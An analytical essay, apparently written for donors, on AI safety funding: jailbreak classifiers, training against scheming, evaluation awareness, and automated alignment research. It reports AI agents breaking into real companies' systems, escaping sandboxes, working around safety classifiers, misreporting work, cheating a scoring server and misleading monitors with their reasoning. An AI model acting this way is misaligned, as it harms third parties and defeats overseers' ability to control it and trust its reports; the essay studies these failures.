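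Researchers working on safeguards have a clear goal and learn quickly when they fall short. A red teamer either gets the forbidden answers or doesn't, and the company can study any successful attack, change the filter and test it again. Outside testing can also be cheap. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the test of its prototype, or about $20 per estimated hour of attack, though staff and computing power probably cost far more.

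The research gives some evidence about marginal returns, which is rare in this field. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers became better at catching attacks as they grew larger and trained on more data. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe stopped improving after using about a quarter of the available examples, but adding the probe had cut their system's computation to an eighth. Spending only on more data would have missed this larger gain.

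Companies also have strong commercial reasons to work on safeguards. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for general use. Three days later the government issued an export control directive, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past those safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes Anthropic's two weeks of work with the government and Amazon to review the evidence. Safeguards can also protect a company's position against competitors. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable's classifiers also react to requests for help developing frontier models, which could hold back rival companies as well as reduce danger.

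A donor who paid for better classifiers at a frontier lab would therefore mostly replace the company's own money. The same donation would probably add more if it paid for independent testers or for research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can undo the training that makes these models refuse requests, and they can switch off any filter. Companies have less reason to prevent this, and AISI has seen much less progress on it.

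Open-weight models also limit the value of a strong filter on a closed model. AISI estimates open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a filter may delay the misuse of a new ability by only that long. AISI argues that the delay is still worth having, because governments and companies can use it to prepare. A few months might be enough to repair a known software flaw, but not to build defences against a new biological weapon.

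### Whether safeguards count as alignment

A filter doesn't change a model's aims. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic inferred that they would be similarly aligned. When Fable's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. On this view, work on safeguards is security engineering. It makes a model harder for criminals to use but doesn't affect what the model does when its user is honest. The companies and testers seem to accept this distinction between safeguards and alignment. AISI reports on safeguards and loss of control in separate chapters, and OpenAI runs one system to detect misuse and another to detect misalignment.

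One reply is that an aligned model does what its developers intend, and they intend it not to help anyone build weapons. This argument is more convincing when the safeguard is training that changes the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques for the improvement. But a model can learn to refuse a list of dangerous requests and still cheat on an ordinary programming task, so even this kind of training addresses only a small part of alignment.

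Tools built to prevent misuse could also help contain a misaligned model. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a classifier's rules could cover the model's own misconduct. OpenAI has built a similar monitor for Astra, which reads an agent's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation if the agent seems to be exceeding its instructions. Such safeguards could prevent some of the harm from a misaligned model without changing its goals.

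A misaligned model would be a different opponent, however. Anthropic can hire hundreds of people to attack a filter and count how often they succeed, but it can't run the same test with a misaligned model more capable than any it has built, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it would otherwise do. There are already small signs of the problem. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. The seven hours in AISI's test measure how well a company can stop a person from misusing its model, so a donor worried mainly about AI systems escaping human control should give that figure little weight.

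## Training models not to deceive or exceed their instructions

Safeguards limit what dishonest users can get from a model. Developers also try to train models to tell the truth and keep to their instructions, which honest users need them to do. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that they had cut deceptive behaviour in two models about thirtyfold. Ten months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

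### A written rule against deception

OpenAI and Apollo were worried about scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. Nobody can observe a model's aims directly, so they counted covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. For example, a coding model acts covertly if it runs half the tests a user asked for and reports that they all passed, but not if it runs them all and misreads a result by mistake.

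Penalising every lie that people catch may only teach a model to lie more carefully. The researchers therefore used deliberative alignment, a method in which a model learns to read a written specification and reason about it before acting. The first rule in their specification forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to report violations, to treat doubtful cases as violations, and to refuse a task and alert someone if it can't comply. The researchers hoped that a model reasoning from general principles would apply them in situations its training had not covered.

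They trained versions of o3 and o4-mini this way and tested them in more than 180 simulated situations. Different researchers had built these situations with different methods, so the models could not pass by repeating what they had learned in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

This was a good check by the field's standards, because the method worked on tasks it was not tuned for. It was not fully independent, since Apollo both led the evaluations and built training environments. Apollo concluded that the method as studied was "not sufficient for future models", according to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*.

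OpenAI also ran a test based on conversations typical of real ChatGPT use, in which a model might claim to have improved a user's code when it hadn't. The training cut deception by a little over half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. The tests used different methods, so their results aren't directly comparable, but this one, the closest to ordinary use, showed a much smaller gain. OpenAI does not fully understand why, but suspects that evaluation awareness may be part of the reason.

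### When a model behaves better under test

The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test. To find out whether these remarks affected the models' behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning. Removing the remarks made covert actions more common, and adding them made covert actions less common. Both the training against deception and ordinary reinforcement learning for capability had made the models more likely to recognise tests.

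This means the measured fall could be larger than the real one. Let q be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, a the rate of covert actions in those runs, and u the rate in the other runs. The measured rate is

m = qa + (1 − q)u

Suppose that before training, the model recognises 20% of tests and acts covertly in 5% of those and 15% of the rest. The measured rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%. After training, it recognises 90% of tests and acts covertly in none of those and 4% of the rest, so the measured rate is 0.1 × 4% = 0.4%. The measured rate has fallen by a factor of more than 30, as o3's did. But if the model doesn't mistake ordinary work for a test, the rate that users experience has fallen from 15% to 4%, a factor of less than four.

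Only the 13% and 0.4% are real measurements. With the other starting figures unchanged, evaluation awareness could explain the entire fall only if the trained model recognised more than 97% of tests. Measuring the share of tests that a model recognises would therefore show how misleading the result could be. The model's written reasoning can reveal only some of these cases, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, misconduct rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers suppressed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, which suggests that the problem is not confined to OpenAI.

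### Incidents on real systems

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* recounts that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained access to its systems. METR later investigated the breach. OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents also broke into Australia's Medicare system and a German coding forum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI also found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing sites.

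Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. In each case, a Claude model had to find hidden information on a fictional target. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a real security company's database. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an exercise that had become impossible, found it couldn't, and broke into a third party's systems.

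The models in the first three incidents ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to released products, but Anthropic says they had their safety training. The incidents are therefore evidence of how much that training achieves without other safeguards. The open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was supposed to have internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

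In July Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September the company no longer accepted this explanation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but separate copies of the model were much more likely to identify signs of a real system when they read the same outputs without the earlier history. When researchers edited the record to make signs of the real internet more obvious, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing.

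Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but acted as though it had permission. When researchers replayed parts of the incident, the model acted against the company in about 69% of runs. Adding evidence that the company was genuine barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals beyond the assigned task or trying to hide evidence of their actions. A model could therefore obey the 2025 rule against covert actions and still break into a stranger's computer to finish a job. Training a model to be honest about its actions differs from training it to respect limits, and Anthropic's incidents mostly concern limits.

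### Misconduct from one model to the next

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and tested eight models on them. One simulation was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Others were ordinary programming tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
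|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox have become much less common, apart from a jump with Mythos 5. The hacking exercise shows no such trend, and Mythos 5.1 did worse on it than Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that the exact ranking depends on details of the automated auditor that ran the tests. The auditor also tries to provoke misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test.

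Evaluation awareness had the opposite effect here to that in OpenAI's study. In every harmful run of the hacking exercise that Anthropic reviewed, the model believed that something about the situation was fake, so the test may make these models look worse than they are. Suppose a model judges 40% of exercises to be simulated, and acts harmfully in 80% of those and in none of the others. Its measured rate is 32%, close to that of the newest models. If it judged only 2% of real tasks to be simulated, its real rate would be 1.6%. But Mythos 5 made this mistake on the real internet, so a developer can't assume that it will be rare in real use.

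Replaying the incidents with newer models gave mixed results. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were generally more cautious than the models involved. But the unreleased model had originally stopped when it recognised a real company, and when researchers replayed that moment, it stopped in only about 5.5% of runs. Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14%, and Opus 5 never did. In these runs, the newer models had to continue from another model's actions, which they might not have taken themselves.

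OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests showed more deception than in its predecessor, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either area.

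Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Astra was also less prone to "model laziness", in which a model stops before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. A company that rewards persistence in its models may therefore weaken the restraint it has paid other researchers to instil.

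### Whether conduct has improved

Training may have improved test scores without improving conduct. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the incidents. One of its monitors, a model that reviews records of other models' actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. It took Mythos 5's written claims about a simulation, sincere or not, as evidence that no real harm was occurring. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

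Other results are hard to reconcile with this reading. Average scores for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from between 4.5 and 5.9 in the older Claude models to about 1.7 in Opus 5 and 1.6 in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained the two newer models, so it could hardly have trained them to pass that test. It also found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the behaviour in situations it had kept out of training. These results still come from simulations, in which a model might behave well because it detects signs of a test without mentioning them.

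OpenAI shelved the planned launch of Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on the company's tests. This is also evidence that developers' tests measure something useful, though they may still miss a great deal.

The second reading is that newer models misbehave less often per action but take many more actions, with less supervision. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, its "best-aligned" model but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic model so far. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the model, explains that the risk is higher because a more capable model can do more damage, its methods are harder to follow, and people have an incentive to let it work alone.

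Long tasks can make this effect very large. If each action has an independent chance p of serious misconduct, the chance of at least one instance in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 10,000, a task of 20 actions goes wrong 0.2% of the time. If training cuts p to 1 in 100,000 but the task grows to 2,000 actions, the chance rises to 2%. The version of the Opus 4.7 incident that Anthropic studied most closely involved more than 2,000 actions.

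Use is growing too. METR reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Staff had reported half that figure a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These ratings may be inflated, but they suggest that employees are giving the models much more of their work.

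The second reading fits most of the evidence better, but it can't explain the results for Mythos 5 or GPT-6.1 Astra. Both did worse than earlier models in tests, and test results don't depend on how much people ordinarily use a model. Training does seem to change how models behave, but a developer can lose the gains when it trains the next model.

Anthropic plausibly attributes some of these setbacks to flawed rewards elsewhere in training. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the company's eight ordinary models attacked the site, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. If the explanation is right, correcting those rewards may do more good than adding another specification. Most of that work has to happen inside the companies that own the training environments.

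### What would settle the question

An incident rate depends heavily on which records a company counts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found six runs with serious misconduct, or one in 23,500. It later found a seventh run among records that this search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious, so the rate became seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. Both rates are correct, but most of the 481 million records probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone. To make rates comparable between models, companies would need to report misconduct per opportunity, using the same definition for each model, along with how long the tasks lasted and how closely people supervised them.

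A company could isolate the effect of the extra training by randomly assigning some of its own programming work to a model that had received it and the rest to an otherwise identical model that hadn't, with the same safeguards on both. If the model without the training committed one serious violation per 10,000 tasks, the company would need roughly 470,000 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half. A large AI company may have that much work, but an outside research group almost certainly doesn't. The company would also need to check that its monitors caught violations equally well in both versions, since a model that had merely learned to hide them would otherwise look safer.

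Companies have begun to publish more about such incidents. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around restrictions on data. Some involved American government sites. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. It plans to publish such reports more often, which would make trends easier to see if the reports included how many opportunities the model had to act this way.

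Outside checks remain limited. Anthropic argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, while listing undetected evaluation awareness among the limitations of its assessment. On 20 October, METR published an outside review of that assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's separate investigation of Anthropic's four incidents has much wider access, including to staff and records from outside the period of the incidents. Donors can fund more reviewers, but reviewers can't compare conduct across models unless the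 companies give them that kind of access.

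## Buying alignment research with computing power

Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, which limits how much money the field can usefully spend. In 2023 OpenAI formed a team to get around this shortage by building an AI system that could do alignment research and running it on a very large amount of computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, but by 2026 AI agents at Anthropic were producing alignment results for less than the hourly cost of a human researcher.

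### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, to be led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. It gave them four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Their first goal, according to the South China Morning Post, was to build a "human-level" AI alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

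One person familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that nobody had said whether the promise meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, and the team was to get 5 units a year. If the company's total tripled every year, the team's share would fall from 5% in the first year to 0.2% in the fourth, even if OpenAI kept its word.

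Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI merged the team into its other research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Wccftech quotes Leike: "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Half a dozen sources told Fortune that the team never received close to 20% and relied on an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. OODA Loop reports that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised amount. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%.

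Most of these sources are anonymous, but they agree with one another and with Leike. If they are right, nobody can tell from this episode what a fifth of a frontier lab's computing power would achieve, because the team never had it.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The team did produce one result that other researchers have built on. People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task in question. To study this with existing models, Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. EleutherAI, a research group that followed up the work, describes three steps:

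1. Researchers train the small model, the supervisor, on a task. It then labels new examples, getting some of them wrong.
2. They train the large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its performance is the ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 75%. The PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor would score 0, and one that did as well as it would have after learning from the correct answers would score 1. The measure becomes unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor got 88% and the ceiling were 90%, a change of one percentage point in the student's result would change the PGR by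 0.5.

When GPT-4 was trained only on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. GPT-4 had presumably learned a lot about these tasks in earlier training, so it could learn what to do from the labels without copying all of the weaker model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training that encouraged GPT-4 to favor its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. This brought its performance close to the level of GPT-3.5.

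Other methods worked best on chess puzzles and on predicting which answers people prefer, so the researchers had not found a method that worked well across all the tasks. EleutherAI tried several variations, but only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of helping consistently. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain training still fell far short of recovering a strong model's full abilities, and that training on human feedback might therefore work poorly for superhuman models.

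The PGR gives researchers a clear number to improve, which is rare in alignment. But they can calculate it only because they already have the correct answers. If a model surpassed everyone who could check it, nobody could measure the ceiling.

Fortune (2024) reported that Burns and his colleague Jan Hendrik Kirchner had left OpenAI by August 2024. Kirchner and Leike later returned to the problem at Anthropic, this time with AI agents doing the research.

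### Nine agents for $18,000

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong training. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer, using a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments, read one another's findings and sent their predictions to a server, which returned a score for performance gap recovered (PGR).

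Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model usage, or $22 per agent-hour.

The researchers then tried the agents' two highest-scoring methods on new kinds of data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

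A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, produced a gain of only 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. Anthropic called the tested method the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report its PGR was 0.78, and the method with the highest score apparently has not had a production trial.

The method that failed on Sonnet 4 treats the supervisor's label as evidence about the right answer. Suppose the strong model thinks there is an 80% chance that people prefer answer A, but the supervisor, which is right 70% of the time, picks B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is right is

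(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

so the corrected label favours A. If the strong model had leaned towards A by only 52%, the result would be 32%, and the supervisor's choice would stand. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences too crudely, so a better attempt might still work.

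The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they changed one test answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels for the five examples they were least sure about. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the cheating they found, but unlimited submissions also let the agents tune honest methods to the test. The transfer to mathematics and programming is therefore better evidence than the 0.97 result.

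### Ten faults and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the approach to ten faults that researchers already knew how to measure. These were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

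For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each copy would read earlier research, write a short paper proposing a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and receive a score. Before each training run, another copy read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.

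The score combined three to five benchmarks per fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, then took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 33%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%. If a method made no improvement on one or more benchmarks, its combined score would be zero.

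Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced misconduct for almost every fault in audits with Petri, a tool that uses one model to provoke bad behaviour in another.

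Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety and up to eight hours to devise each training method. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

Chen and colleagues caution against comparing the two results directly. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents could revise theirs over about 150 scored attempts per fault. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' result. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50% and each measurement had a standard error of five points, the best would appear to score about 63%. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero,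 though revision might have fixed this. Researchers at frontier labs might also have produced stronger ideas.

The choice of human baseline also makes a large difference. On deception, Anthropic compares its agents' average of 85% with an average of 20% for six human proposals. But it also says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see the results as supporting a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

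### The price of an hour

The August agents cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. The $4 covers only use of the language model, whereas the $22 in April also covered training, so agents did not necessarily become five times cheaper. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960 plus the graphics chips, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

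If the two people who tuned methods in April worked eight hours a day for seven days at $150 an hour, they would have cost $16,800, close to the $18,000 that Anthropic spent on the agents. On these assumptions, similar sums bought 112 human hours and 800 agent hours, and the agents got a much better score.

However, more agent hours did not always make the models much safer. For two faults, Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by benchmark score and audited four from across each ranking. Audit scores in the table run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

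| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The methods near the middle achieved almost all of the improvement. Better methods raised the benchmark score but barely changed the audit results. With only four methods for each fault, the true pattern could be slow, steady gains, and the small models may also have reached the limit of what they could learn. But this is direct evidence about marginal returns, and it suggests that a funder should not assume that doubling agent hours will produce a much safer model.

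The agents' success also depended on which benchmarks people chose. When a team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 11.9%.

The checks for side effects were also weak. Anthropic says the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the check because it had too few test questions to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

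Another experiment tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72% after Anthropic's full training.

This result is more encouraging than the failed trial on Sonnet 4, though Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the comparison covers only the ten faults. Nobody tested whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning, which Anthropic's incidents suggest can undo earlier progress.

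### A question without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no benchmark to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. One was about how language models' personas are structured and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect that the data given to a model has changed in character. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for graphics chips. The original papers' authors then graded its work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

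The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The graders thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

The agents did poorly when those ideas ran into difficulties. They tested the ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data, failed, and concluded that no method of that kind could work, which its grader called "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, but the agents mostly responded by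 adding caveats.

A larger budget would probably not have helped, since both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, yet its paper had many of the same faults.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Some of the study's lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Developers have since released stronger models. But Chen and colleagues' agents ran on Opus 4.8 too, so the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks than from the model's general ability.

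### Who chooses the question

Alignment research involves many judgements that no benchmark can score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are most concerned about tasks that lack a clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Examples include deciding what a model's good behaviour in today's tests implies about a more capable successor, and combining many results into a single estimate of risk.

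If each of ten independent tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, the chance that all ten miss it is one in 10 billion. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognises every test and behaves well throughout, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. Agents could run a thousand more tests of the same kind without reducing that minimum.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors in automated research to be harder to find than those in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, and copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots. In most sciences later experiments would expose such errors, but a developer might deploy a misaligned model before that happened. Resolution, which one of the paper's authors leads, hopes to use theory to catch these errors sooner.

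These arguments don't undermine the results on the ten faults, where people had chosen and checked the benchmarks in advance. For problems like those, a shortage of researchers is no longer a good reason to doubt that money can buy progress. Anthropic has published the code for its agents, so a university group with a few thousand dollars could try the same approach on a small open model.

But cheap agents could worsen the bias towards easier problems that Wentworth described, because they produce tangible results faster than people do. Wen and colleagues hope for the opposite effect. They argue that time spent on well-specified problems leaves researchers less time for vaguer and riskier work, so handing those problems to agents should free people for that work. That depends on whether employers and funders will pay for work whose results are harder to show.

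Even then, the time people need to choose questions and design tests would limit the gains. Suppose a project takes researchers 100 hours of that work and 300 hours of running experiments. If agents take over all the experiments, the same researchers can complete four times as many projects. Buying more agent hours won't raise that number, because each project still needs 100 hours from people. A funder who has already paid for enough agents to run the experiments would do better to hire someone who can design a good test.

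Wen and colleagues also think that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues suggest automating part of that work with software that turns a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test. But they warn that some faults may appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each trial had lasted two days, the five agents that tried about 150 methods in 48 hours could have completed only five trials.

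## Philanthropic grants beside the safety budgets of AI companies

Frontier AI companies employ many alignment researchers and control the models and computing power that much of the research needs. A donor therefore has to know what the companies already pay for, and what they would soon pay for without a grant. The companies have disclosed little about either.

### What the companies disclose

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the leading labs for figures on their staff, and they declined. She then asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate, which she published in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

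Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, so it will have missed people whose public profiles don't mention safety. Its count also included security staff, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty programmes, who are rewarded for reporting faults. Many of these people do no alignment research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but offered no others. Anthropic objected partly to the definition, saying that safety is part of the work of all its key teams. Depending on the definition, an engineer who spends one day a week on safety could count as one person, a fifth of a person or nobody.

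For comparison, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* put the number of technical safety researchers worldwide at about 600. The two counts use different definitions and dates, but they suggest that a large share of the field works for a few companies.

In September 2026, Anthropic published another measure, the share of its AI research computing power that went to safety. The share was about 6% in a sample week in July, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called the figure conservative because it had counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. If such work took up 10% of the total, assigning half of it to safety would raise safety's share from 6% to 11%.

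News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* give it as the share of computing for AI-driven research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven research. The 6% is not in dispute, but it covers one week at one company, which classified the work itself. Anthropic also acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on people.

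Converting the 6% into dollars requires guessing how much of Anthropic's computing spending went on research. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and some of that went on running Claude for customers. If a third went on research, and the July week was typical, safety research used about $180 million of computing in six months. If all of it went on research, the figure would be about $540 million. Neither figure includes salaries. Even the lower one is more than Coefficient Giving's entire commitment to Resolution, which covers a longer period.

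AI companies do not routinely publish full safety budgets, so a precise dollar figure deserves little trust unless it comes with a filing or a stated method. Public promises are not much more reliable. OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently received far less than the fifth of computing power the company had promised it.

### When a grant replaces a company's work

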